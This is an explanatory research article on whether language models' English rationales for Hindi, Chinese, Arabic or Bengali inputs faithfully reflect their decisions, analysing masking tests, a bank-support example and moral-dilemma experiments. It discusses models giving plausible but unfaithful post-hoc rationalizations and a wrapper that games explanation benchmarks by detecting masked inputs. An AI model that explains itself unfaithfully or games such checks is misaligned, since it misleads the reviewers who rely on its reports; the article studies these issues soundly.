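# Explaining in English when the input is in another language: does the explanation still reflect what the model did?

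## What an English explanation of a non-English input could reflect

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read a text in one language and write about it in another. Companies and public services use them to handle messages in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese when the staff who check the model's work read English. The model judges the untranslated message and explains its judgement in English. That explanation can read well without reflecting how the model reached its judgement.

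*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a bank's support desk. A customer writes in Hindi that a payment over UPI, India's instant payment system, has left their account but has not arrived. The back office needs both facts to look for a pending transfer or a reversal. Sometimes the model instead writes in English that the transaction failed, which a clerk could easily take to mean that no money moved. The paper offers this case as an illustration and gives no count. It attributes reporting in English to developers' preferences, company policy, and tools and benchmarks that assume English.

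Here, the input language is the language of the text the model judges, and the explanation language is the language the user tells it to explain in. If the input is a Hindi message, an explanation in English is an English-pivot explanation, and one in Hindi is a native-language explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, for instance, can produce plausible explanations that are not faithful, because it learns to sound like those people and nothing in the training ties its sentences to the model's computation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that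 a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it and takes it to be the real basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

Asking readers how faithful an explanation seems does not help either, because anyone who could tell by reading would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A measurable benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. The clerk with the English report is in an even weaker position, because he often cannot read the message either.

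Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because every explanation simplifies. That suits a comparison of languages, where the aim is to find which of two explanations of the same decision is closer to the model's computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes. Sun also trained models to score better on one such test for reasoning text and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other tests. A finding that one explanation is less faithful than another therefore applies only to the test used.

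Researchers disagree about how faithful we should expect a model's explanations to be. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' explanations of themselves highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, with the explained answer held fixed, a model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour better than a different model's explanations do, in all five model families tested. The explanations therefore seem to carry some information specific to the model that wrote them, so it is worth asking whether any of it is lost when the language changes.

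### Where English can enter

English can come into the process at five points, and an experiment on one of them does not settle the others.

1. **Translation of the input.** A translation system, or the model itself, turns the Hindi message into English before the judgement. An error at this point passes into the answer and the explanation alike. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) keeps this step apart from answering in English by using two instructions, one to respond in English and one to output an English translation and nothing more.
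2. **The model's internal states.** Between reading and writing, a model computes with long lists of numbers. These may lie closer to English words than to Hindi ones even when no English appears in the input or the output.
3. **A chain of thought.** This is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A model can reason in English about a Hindi message and then answer in either language.
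4. **A rationale after the answer.** The model first commits itself, for example by sending the message to a particular queue, and then writes a few English sentences of justification.
5. **A description by a separate tool.** Another program takes the numbers inside the model and puts them into English. The model under study writes none of this text, so a mistake in it may be the tool's own.

A clerk may see the same words, "transaction failed", whether the customer's complaint was translated before the model judged it or only when the model wrote its rationale. If the earlier translation dropped half of the complaint, the model may have judged the shortened message sensibly. If the model judged the full complaint and the rationale left half of it out, that is a different fault and needs a different fix.

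### A changed explanation or a changed decision

The order in which a model writes things limits what can influence what. Sun gives the two orders as formulas. Let x be the input, ŷ the answer, z a rationale and r a chain of thought, and read "~ p(ŷ | x)" as "drawn from a probability distribution that depends on x". When the answer comes first:

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

With a chain of thought:

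r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

In the first pair, the model writes the rationale after giving its answer, so the rationale cannot alter that answer. In the second pair, the chain of thought directly influences the answer, so its language may affect the decision.

There is a complication, and a good deal of the evidence turns on it. The user normally states the explanation language at the start, in the prompt, before the model has written anything. Taking that instruction out of x and calling it ℓ turns the answer-first case into:

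ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, ℓ), then z ~ p(z | x, ℓ, ŷ)

The English rationale still has no effect on the answer, but the instruction to write one may affect it. Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about their prompts, which give the language instruction before the model writes a label, evidence copied from the input, and an explanation, in that order.

Several experiments show that asking for an explanation can change a model's answers, though none of them varies the language. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It got 92% right with no explanation requested, 88% when it had to score the importance of each word afterwards, and 85% when it had to score the words first. The scores in the 88% condition came after the label, so they could not have affected it, but the drop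 from 92% is only four sentences. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found an effect in the other direction on a graduate economics exam. Across 60 tasks and 38 models, asking for an explanation raised the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. In exam answers the working may come before the result, so part of that gain could come from the reasoning rather than the request.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, separated the two more clearly. They had three models answer a survey on affordable housing in the role of respondents, and gave each model the same prompts in three formats: choose only, choose and then explain, and explain and then choose. Each cell in the table gives the share of 360 comparisons in which the answer matched the choose-only answer.

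| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Asking Qwen and Gemma for an explanation changed almost none of their answers when they chose first, but changed a fifth to a third when they explained first. Phi-4 gave a different answer a fifth of the time even when it chose first. Each run was an independent random sample, so some of the disagreement is noise, and sampling a new explanation adds more variation. Still, ordinary noise also affects the left-hand column, where agreement is close to 100% for Qwen and Gemma.

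A change in a model's decision is different from a change in how faithfully the model explains it. An explanation becomes less faithful when it matches the computation behind the decision less closely. If the model decides differently, its explanation of the new decision may be just as faithful as its explanation of the old one. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) found that moral verdicts shift with the language in which a model reasons. This result concerns decisions, and they expressly make no claim to observe the internal computation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures how much answers depend on the reasoning text, and shows that damaging this text lowers accuracy by different amounts in different languages.

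Explaining in English could change a model's answers even if its accuracy stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues report that accuracy on non-English inputs differs by at most 0.01 between native-language and English explanations, which is good evidence that the model understands the input about equally well in both cases. But a model that gets 80 of 100 items right under each instruction could still give different answers on as many as 40 items, if it gets different items wrong each time.

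One remedy is to collect the answer without mentioning an explanation, hold it fixed, and then ask for an explanation in each language. This keeps the instruction ℓ out of the first step, but the experiment no longer resembles a deployed system that writes everything in one pass. For experiments that do use a single pass, Huang and colleagues caution that two different prompts effectively make two different models. Anyone who tests an explanation by altering the input has to rerun the model under the prompt that produced the explanation, so a test of English and Hindi explanations is also, to a small extent, a test of two models.

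### Faithful and wrong

An explanation can also accurately reflect the model's computation but be wrong about the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may make a wrong prediction and faithfully report the reasoning behind the error. Jacovi and Goldberg require explanation methods to work for incorrect outputs too, so evaluators should not score faithfulness against the correct answer.

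Suppose the bank's model also sorts messages into queues. If it read the Hindi message as a report of a failed payment, sent it to the queue for failed payments and wrote "transaction failed", the explanation is faithful, but the model misunderstood the message. If it wrote the same explanation but sent the message to the queue for missing credits, it probably used the clause about the money not arriving, which the explanation leaves out. An engineer could tell the two cases apart by deleting that clause and seeing whether the message changes queue. Correcting the English would not fix the misreading or the mismatch.

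### Three language conditions

Banerjee and colleagues write their conditions as input language, arrow, explanation language, with L for any language other than English:

- **EN→EN:** English input, English explanation.
- **L→L:** for example Hindi input, Hindi explanation.
- **L→EN:** Hindi input, English explanation.

Comparing L→L with L→EN changes only the explanation language. Comparing EN→EN with L→EN changes the input language, and comparing EN→EN with L→L changes both, a confound that Li and colleagues set out to remove from moral testing. A clean comparison also keeps the model, task, answer labels, output order and sampling settings the same, and either holds the answer fixed or checks it item by item.

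The language of the instructions is easy to overlook. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on all 27 combinations of instruction, content and response language in English, Spanish and Chinese. The response language affected task success far more than the other two did. They did not measure faithfulness, but the result is a reason to state all three languages. Banerjee and colleagues write all their instructions in English. For a Hindi text, their L→L condition therefore combines an English request with a Hindi explanation, while in L→EN both are in English. Neither condition covers a Hindi-speaking user who writes the whole prompt in Hindi.

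The three conditions also leave out EN→L, an English input with a Hindi explanation. Without it, or a pairing such as Hindi with Arabic, we can't tell whether a drop in faithfulness from L→L to L→EN is due to English in particular or to any mismatch between the languages of the input and explanation.

### Multilingual tests before 2025

For some years before this, researchers had tested attribution methods in several languages. These methods explain an output by scoring how important each input word was to it, rather than in sentences. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) studied eight of them on mBERT and XLM-R, two models trained on text in about a hundred languages, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave a model an English sentence and its translation, matched the words of the two,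 and used the correlation between the importance scores as a measure of faithfulness. The correlation ranged from almost 0 to 0.72, depending on the method and its settings, and the methods that did best on this measure were not the ones whose highlights best matched people's. The measure assumes that a model treats a sentence and its translation alike, which may not be true.

In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) tested whether attribution works as well on multilingual models as on single-language ones, using English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. In one deletion test on French, where random attributions score 1, the French-only model scored 1.51 and XLM-R scored 1.055. The smaller mBERT mostly scored higher than its single-language counterparts, and most of the gaps became very small under a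 gentler version of the test. Zhao and Aletras suspect the gaps come from differences in how the models split words into tokens.

Neither study could have varied the explanation language, because their explanations consisted of words highlighted in the input and numerical importance scores. The language can vary only when the model explains itself in sentences, and Banerjee and colleagues observe that earlier cross-lingual studies typically kept even those explanations in the language of the input.

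## The direct test: quoted evidence under an English or a native-language rationale

Banerjee and colleagues had two language models classify the same non-English texts twice, once with a rationale in the language of the text and once with one in English. Each time, the model also quoted the words that supported its answer, and the team checked whether hiding those words changed the answer. No other published experiment found so far varies only the language of the explanation and measures faithfulness.

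The texts come from three English benchmarks. In e-SNLI the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In FEVER it checks a claim against sentences from Wikipedia. In HateXplain it sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. The team translated the test items into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali with NLLB-200, an open translation model, and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models from 2024.

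The model is prompted to give a label, then copy one to three short evidence spans from the input, then write a rationale of one to three sentences. The evidence spans stay in Hindi even when the rationale is in English. The design depends on this because evidence from both conditions has to go through the same test.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and span agreement

Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to input x, E the words in the model's evidence spans, H the words that people chose as evidence, and N the number of items. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

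- comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x with E masked)]
- sufficiency = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = f(x with everything except E masked)]
- span agreement = 2·|E ∩ H| / (|E| + |H|)

Comprehensiveness is the share of answers that change when placeholders replace the evidence. Sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only the evidence remains. Span agreement compares the words the model picked with the words people picked, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical choices. It is evidence of plausibility, since a model can pick the same words as people without having used them to reach its answer.

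The first two measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of English datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The original measures use the change in the model's probability for its label. Sufficiency in *ERASER* is the probability lost when only the evidence remains, so a lower score is better, whereas a higher score is better in the version above. Counting changed labels is also less sensitive, because a model that drops from 95% to 55% certainty may keep its label and count as unaffected.

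### The umbrella example

One Hindi item from e-SNLI shows how the scores work. The premise, "barish ho rahi thi, isliye usne chhata liya aur ghar se nikli", means "it was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house". Its first four words mean "it was raining". The hypothesis, "usne barish ki wajah se chhata istemal kiya", means "she used an umbrella because of the rain". Qwen answers "entailment" under both instructions but quotes different evidence.

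| | Hindi rationale | English rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "barish ho rahi thi"; "chhata liya" | "barish ho rahi thi" |
| Premise after masking | ___ isliye usne ___ aur ghar se nikli | ___ isliye usne chhata liya aur ghar se nikli |
| New label | neutral | entailment |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Span agreement | 2·6 / (6 + 12) = 0.67 | 2·4 / (4 + 12) = 0.50 |

Banerjee and colleagues report the two agreement scores but not the human evidence used to compute them. The calculations in the table assume that this evidence, H, is the whole twelve-word premise, which reproduces both scores. In their appendix, for a slightly shorter version of the item, they instead match five words of a translated human explanation to the input. Using those five words as H would give scores of 0.36 and 0.22. Agreement is lower under the English instruction with either choice of H, yet the paper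 uses this item as its main illustration of high agreement with low comprehensiveness.

They give no sufficiency result for the item, which would require masking everything except the evidence. Read literally, the formula masks the hypothesis too, so Qwen would have to decide whether "it was raining" entails a blanked-out hypothesis. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) avoided this problem in similar tests by altering only the main paragraph and leaving questions and hypotheses whole.

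The paper concludes that "chhata liya" (took an umbrella), which the English run left out, probably drove the decision. That is plausible, but checking it would require another run with only those two words masked. The Hindi run also masked more words than the English run (six versus four), which by itself makes the answer more likely to change. In the appendix's version of the item, Qwen quotes both spans under both instructions, so the quoted evidence is the same.

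### Results

Each cell below gives the score with a native-language rationale, then the score with an English one.

| Task and input | Qwen, compreh. | Qwen, suff. | Llama, compreh. | Llama, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.635 → 0.573 | 0.298 → 0.362 |
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.678 → 0.604 | 0.271 → 0.334 |
| e-SNLI, Arabic | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.781 → 0.662 | 0.194 → 0.289 |
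| e-SNLI, Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.445 → 0.401 | 0.412 → 0.468 |
| FEVER, Chinese | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 | 0.170 → 0.138 | 0.712 → 0.749 |
| FEVER, Hindi | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.247 → 0.199 | 0.621 → 0.674 |
| FEVER, Arabic | 0.634 → 0.240 | 0.298 → 0.524 | 0.317 → 0.120 | 0.573 → 0.691 |
| FEVER, Bengali | 0.356 → 0.172 | 0.487 → 0.612 | 0.552 → 0.427 | 0.398 → 0.489 |
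| HateXplain, Chinese | 0.714 → 0.520 | 0.248 → 0.378 | 0.884 → 0.676 | 0.112 → 0.256 |
| HateXplain, Hindi | 0.616 → 0.567 | 0.312 → 0.361 | 0.820 → 0.804 | 0.159 → 0.178 |
| HateXplain, Arabic | 0.643 → 0.533 | 0.289 → 0.367 | 0.793 → 0.779 | 0.184 → 0.201 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.274 → 0.332 | 0.810 → 0.788 | 0.171 → 0.194 |

Comprehensiveness falls and sufficiency rises in all 24 comparisons. Nineteen of the falls in comprehensiveness are statistically significant in a permutation test, which shuffles the two conditions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces so large a gap. The five that are not significant are mostly in Bengali. Accuracy barely changes.

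The size of the effect varies a great deal. The median fall in comprehensiveness is about 0.09. The abstract's figure of up to 5.7 times comes from Qwen on Hindi FEVER, where comprehensiveness falls by 0.478, from 0.579 to 0.101. On the same items Llama's score falls by 0.048, a tenth as much, although the two models are almost the same size. Because two small models differ this much, the experiment gives little basis for predicting what a much larger one would do.

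Span agreement rises under the English instruction in 12 of the 16 comparisons on e-SNLI and FEVER. For Bengali e-SNLI on Qwen, it rises from 0.375 to 0.507. Banerjee and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off: English brings the evidence closer to what people would choose, but the answer depends on it less. On HateXplain, agreement rises in only four of eight comparisons, never by more than 0.04, and for Bengali on Qwen it drops from 0.359 to 0.280.

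The authors treat English input with an English explanation as an approximate upper bound on explanation quality, but native-language explanations score higher on comprehensiveness in 18 of 24 cases. On FEVER, Qwen scores only 0.271 when everything is in English, below all four native-language conditions. So the low FEVER scores under an English instruction may come less from a language mismatch than from something about English explanations on this task.

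Memory may partly account for this. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can answer from what it learned in training without using the text it is given, so masking the text changes nothing. One FEVER example, whether Cairo is the capital of Egypt, could be answered this way. But memory alone can't explain why the evidence mattered in 93% of Chinese items when Qwen explained its answers in Chinese and in 50% when it explained them in English.

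### Why evidence written first can still change

The model writes the rationale after the evidence, so the rationale can't influence the evidence. But the instruction to explain in English is already in the prompt when the model picks its first evidence span, so it can affect that choice as well as the label.

To test this, the team reversed the order and asked for the rationale before the evidence. With Qwen, they reversed only the English condition, and comprehensiveness moved by at most 0.008. With Llama, they reversed both conditions on e-SNLI, and the Hindi gap stayed at 0.074. If the English sentences steered the choice of evidence, writing them first should have strengthened the effect. The instruction to explain in English therefore seems to affect the choice of evidence more than the resulting sentences do.

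The paper gives two different figures for how much the evidence overlapped between the two orders, 0.78 in the main text and 0.87 in the appendix. Both are averages of the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either set. Either figure would mean that most of the evidence stayed the same. The paper doesn't report the more useful overlap, between the evidence quoted under the Hindi instruction and the evidence quoted under the English one, so readers can't tell how often the explanation language changed the evidence.

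The two prompts also differ in more than the language they name. The native-language prompt includes an instruction not to paraphrase the evidence, while the English prompt includes one to keep the evidence in the original language and not translate it. These instructions are sensible, but they could change how much a model copies.

The team also tried five wordings of each prompt on e-SNLI. For Hindi on Qwen, the gap of 0.258 is about eight times the standard deviation across wordings, so the choice of wording is unlikely to explain it. Llama's gaps are smaller relative to this variation, ranging from 0.044 in Bengali to 0.119 in Arabic, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.035. The direction of the gap is the same throughout, but the paper's figure of roughly ten times the variation is too high for Llama.

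### What a rise in sufficiency means

Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two scores have to be read together. Higher sufficiency usually counts as better evidence, and by that measure alone half of these results would favour English. But if the evidence alone produces the answer, and removing it leaves the answer in place, the model could have reached that answer from other words. The quotation can then justify the answer without being what the decision rested on. Banerjee and colleagues call this combination the signature of "post-hoc rationalization", a reason supplied after the fact.

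The same pair of scores can arise when the input repeats itself. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of an online comment that contains two personal attacks, of which the annotators marked one. By their probability-based measures, sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack was enough for the model to keep its label. The marked attack was still a good reason for that label. The umbrella item also repeats itself, since the hypothesis mentions the rain again. A model that used both mentions but quoted only one would be giving an incomplete account, which is a lesser fault than inventing a reason.

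A strong default label can also produce these scores. In another example from Carton and colleagues, the comment is a harmless "makes sense . have a good one .", and the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. Sufficiency is 0.971 and comprehensiveness is 0, and no quotation from the comment could have scored better. Carton and colleagues recommend running the model on an empty input and rescaling both scores against the result. On English FEVER, this correction mostly removed a large gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims. The cross-lingual experiment has no empty-input baseline.

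Adding the two scores helps to separate these readings. Each item has four possible outcomes, and each outcome adds 0, 1 or 2 to the combined score:

| | Evidence alone keeps the answer | Evidence alone changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the evidence changes the answer | needed and enough: 2 | needed but not enough: 1 |
| Masking the evidence keeps the answer | enough but not needed: 1 | neither: 0 |

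Averaged over all items, this gives:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = 1 + (share needed and enough) − (share neither)

The sum can range from 0 to 2. The paper reports 54 pairs of scores, counting the English-only condition. Their sums average 0.92, and 47 of them are between 0.85 and 1.00. On average, masking the evidence changes the answer almost as often as masking everything else. If the evidence were a random half of the words, the sum would average exactly 1, because the two halves would be interchangeable. Random evidence much shorter than half would usually score lower, so a sum of 0.9 from a few words might be fairly good. Only one of the 54 sums exceeds 1. In all the others, including nearly every native-language condition, items where the evidence was neither needed nor enough outnumber items where it was both.

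Because the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency stays nearly constant, a fall in one almost guarantees a rise in the other. The 24 falls in comprehensiveness and the 24 rises in sufficiency are therefore nearly the same finding.

In 12 of the 24 comparisons, the changes in comprehensiveness and sufficiency cancel to within 0.02. For Hindi hate speech on Qwen, for example, comprehensiveness falls by 0.049 and sufficiency rises by 0.049. In this case, the answer changes less often under both kinds of masking with the English instruction, which could happen even if the evidence were the same.

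The sum falls by more than 0.05 in nine comparisons, six of which are Qwen on e-SNLI or FEVER. It drops from 0.913 to 0.713 on Hindi FEVER and from 0.972 to 0.848 on Hindi e-SNLI. It never rises by more than 0.012. These falls are better evidence against the English condition than the pattern the authors emphasise, because greater stability alone would leave the sum unchanged.

The pattern the paper describes is the "enough but not needed" outcome. The share of such items is at most sufficiency and at least sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. For Hindi FEVER on Qwen, it is at most 33% with a Hindi rationale and at least 51% with an English one, so it is higher with the English rationale. This is the only one of the 24 comparisons where the published averages are enough to establish an increase. For Hindi e-SNLI, the share could be between 0 and 25% in one condition and between 0 and 39%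 in the other. Counting the four outcomes item by item would give the exact shares, and the researchers must already have the data to do this.

### What the masked runs leave open

The paper doesn't report how long the evidence spans were. A model that lists many words can pass the masking test unfairly, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared only explanations with the same number of words. When they let a seven-billion-parameter model list any number of words instead of one, its score on a set of tweets rose from 0.120 to 0.216 without further training.

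Shorter quotations can't explain the whole cross-lingual result, though, because they should lower sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness, and sufficiency rose everywhere. If the models quoted slightly less under the English instruction and also kept their answers more often whatever was masked, comprehensiveness would fall a lot and sufficiency would rise a little, which is what happens with Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI.

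Whether the answers became more stable depends partly on the prompt for the masked runs, which the paper doesn't give. If the masked Hindi text was run with the original instructions, each condition had its own prompt at this stage too, and Huang and colleagues' warning that two prompts effectively make two models applies. Madsen and colleagues did document this step. They opened a new session, used the same classification prompt before and after masking, told the model that words might be missing, and let it answer "unknown". Without that last option, a model given a row of blanks has to guess or default to the label it gives most often.

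How a model treats masked text can greatly affect these scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper that detects masked inputs and treats them differently. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of one method's highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Qwen has no such wrapper, but a prompt that changes how it handles incomplete text could shift the scores in the same way, on a smaller scale.

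A small extension would separate the two causes. The team could mask the evidence from the Hindi run and the evidence from the English run in turn, testing both versions under both prompts. If the gap depended on which evidence was masked, the models had chosen less relevant words. If it depended on the prompt, the explanation language had mostly affected how readily the models changed their answers.

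A comparison with random evidence would also be useful. DeYoung and colleagues included one in their English tests. On e-SNLI, the best method scored 0.437 for comprehensiveness, far above the 0.081 for random words. On FEVER, highlights taken from the model's attention weights scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random words. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether Qwen's 0.101 on Hindi FEVER is any better than random words would score. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) similarly found that sufficiency can rank methods but means little as an absolute number, and that it mainly reflects the effect of the text outside the evidence.

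The paper also gives no value for N, the number of items in its formulas. The English test sets contain 9,824 items for e-SNLI and 1,924 for HateXplain, and the team may have used all of them or a few hundred. The paper doesn't describe how the models' outputs were sampled either. If there was any randomness, some labels would have changed with nothing masked, and a second run on the unmasked text would have shown how many. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating a single run as definitive for this reason.

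### Hate speech, translation and the error types

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the hate-speech results to a loss of slang, mixed-language phrasing and culturally specific expressions. In their Chinese example, when asked for a Chinese rationale, Llama quotes a slur and the claim that the group are all trash. Masking the quoted text lowers the label from hate speech to offensive. When asked for an English rationale, Llama leaves out the slur and quotes the insult and the demand that the group leave the city. Masking this text doesn't change the label, presumably because the slur is still in the input.

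The example is persuasive, but its Chinese text, like all the other non-English items, is a machine translation of an English post. Any local slang or mixing of languages in these items came from the translation system, so the experiment can't show how English explanations handle abuse as people actually write it in Hindi or Bengali. For Llama, comprehensiveness on this task falls by only 0.014 to 0.022 in Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

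Two bilingual annotators per language reviewed 50 translated items and found the meaning fully preserved in 86% of the Bengali items and 90 to 92% of the others. The original label no longer fitted 2 to 4% of the items. Both conditions use the same translations, so ordinary translation errors shouldn't favour one over the other. However, the check covered meaning, and a translated sentence can keep its meaning without being one that a native speaker would write.

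Translation causes more trouble for span agreement. e-SNLI includes words that annotators highlighted in English, but the team instead translated the annotators' free-text explanations and searched the input for matching words. On average, this found 72% of the explanation's words in English but only 47% in Arabic, where prefixes and verb forms often prevent an exact match. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used Danish and Italian film-review sentences on which native speakers had marked the evidence. They always kept prompt and input in the same language, so they did not test the effect of explanation language, but highlights of that kind would suit a cross-lingual test better than translated explanations.

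The paper also sorts Qwen's items into four types, according to what happened to span agreement and comprehensiveness:

| Type | e-SNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement up, comprehensiveness down | 41% | 18% |
| Agreement down, comprehensiveness up | 12% | 9% |
| Both down | 22% | 51% |
| Both up | 7% | 4% |
| Mixed or no change | 18% | 18% |

These shares don't fit the main results. Comprehensiveness on a single item is either 1 or 0, so it can only fall if it was 1 with the native-language rationale. Qwen's average with that rationale was 0.61 on e-SNLI, so at most 61% of items could fall, but the table has 63%. On HateXplain the limit is 66% and the table has 69%. If "down" instead means "low under the English instruction", the English averages imply 53% and 44%, which don't match the table either. The authors call the shares approximate. The worked examples are still useful as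 illustrations, but the percentages shouldn't be used as evidence.

### The advice to audit in the input language

All the faithfulness scores test only the quoted words, not the English prose. A model could quote exactly the right Hindi words and then write "transaction failed", as in the bank example, without lowering its score. Testing the prose would require checking whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to other inputs, as studies of counterfactual examples do.

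Three bilingual annotators per language rated how convincing the rationales were, for 100 items per condition, and the ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67. But the paper doesn't report the average rating for each condition, so its evidence for one half of the trade-off, that readers find the English rationales more convincing, is indirect and comes from word overlap.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness in the input language, reporting both masking scores alongside any overlap measure, and treating English rationales as summaries for convenience. For hate speech, they advise developers to prioritize native-language explanations. Their advice on English rationales is prudent whatever caused the gap, since nobody has shown that these rationales are more than summaries.

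The advice to audit in the input language needs qualifying, because the native-language rationales were not tested either and the native-language evidence was seldom both necessary and sufficient. Also, if a bank's system runs with an English instruction and an auditor asks it for Hindi explanations instead, the auditor is examining evidence that the system might not have quoted in normal use. It would be safer to keep the English instruction, have someone who reads Hindi examine the Hindi words the system quotes, and run the masking test on those words.

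## Moral verdicts when the languages of the dilemma and of the reasoning are varied separately

Banerjee and colleagues tested the evidence that models quote and reported only average accuracy for the answers. Li and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese, told them to reason in English or Chinese, and checked whether the verdict changed. They did not measure faithfulness, so their results concern the models' decisions and not how well the models explain them.

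In the opening example, a wealthy couple's son has been dating a recovering addict for six months. She is pregnant, and his parents refuse to support her unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents when the dilemma and the reasoning were both in English, and in their favor when both were in Chinese.

### Two languages, four conditions

That comparison changes both the language of the story and the language of the reasoning. A different verdict may come from how the model interpreted the Chinese version of the story, or from how it weighed the dilemma while reasoning in Chinese.

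Other multilingual tests of moral judgement also fail to separate the language of the dilemma from the language of the reasoning. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and always prompted them in the language of the dilemma. On a benchmark with human judgements collected separately in each language, the models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The one model examined in detail gave written reasoning that differed much less between languages and was mainly utilitarian in five of the six. Because the languages always matched, the results don't show whether the low Hindi score came from misreading Hindi or from reasoning badly in it.

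Li and colleagues therefore added the two mismatched conditions, an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese dilemma with English reasoning. In the paternity case, the model condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English and sided with them whenever it reasoned in Chinese, regardless of the dilemma's language.

To measure this over many dilemmas, let Y(s, t) be the share of cases in which a model judges the story's author to be in the wrong, where s is the language of the story and t the language of the reasoning. With EN for English and ZH for Chinese:

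- input effect = ½ ( |Y(ZH, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(ZH, ZH) − Y(EN, ZH)| )
- reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(EN, ZH) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(ZH, ZH) − Y(ZH, EN)| )

Each formula changes one language, holds the other fixed, and averages the two possible comparisons. The absolute values keep a harsher result in one comparison from cancelling a more lenient one in the other. Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave these shares on dilemmas from Reddit:

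| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Its input effect is ½ (2.5 + 2.8) = 2.65 percentage points, and its reasoning effect is ½ (21.2 + 26.5) = 23.85 points. A test that used the same language for the dilemma and the reasoning would have shown only the drop from 54.9% to 30.9%.

### The dilemmas, the models and the instruction

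The team collected 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They also took 1,048 multiple-choice dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark, and rewrote them as first-person stories with the same question. Language models translated each set into the other language. The translation prompts allowed cultural adaptation, so in one Reddit story YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link. Translating a story could therefore also move it to China, which probably makes the input effect larger than changing the language alone would.

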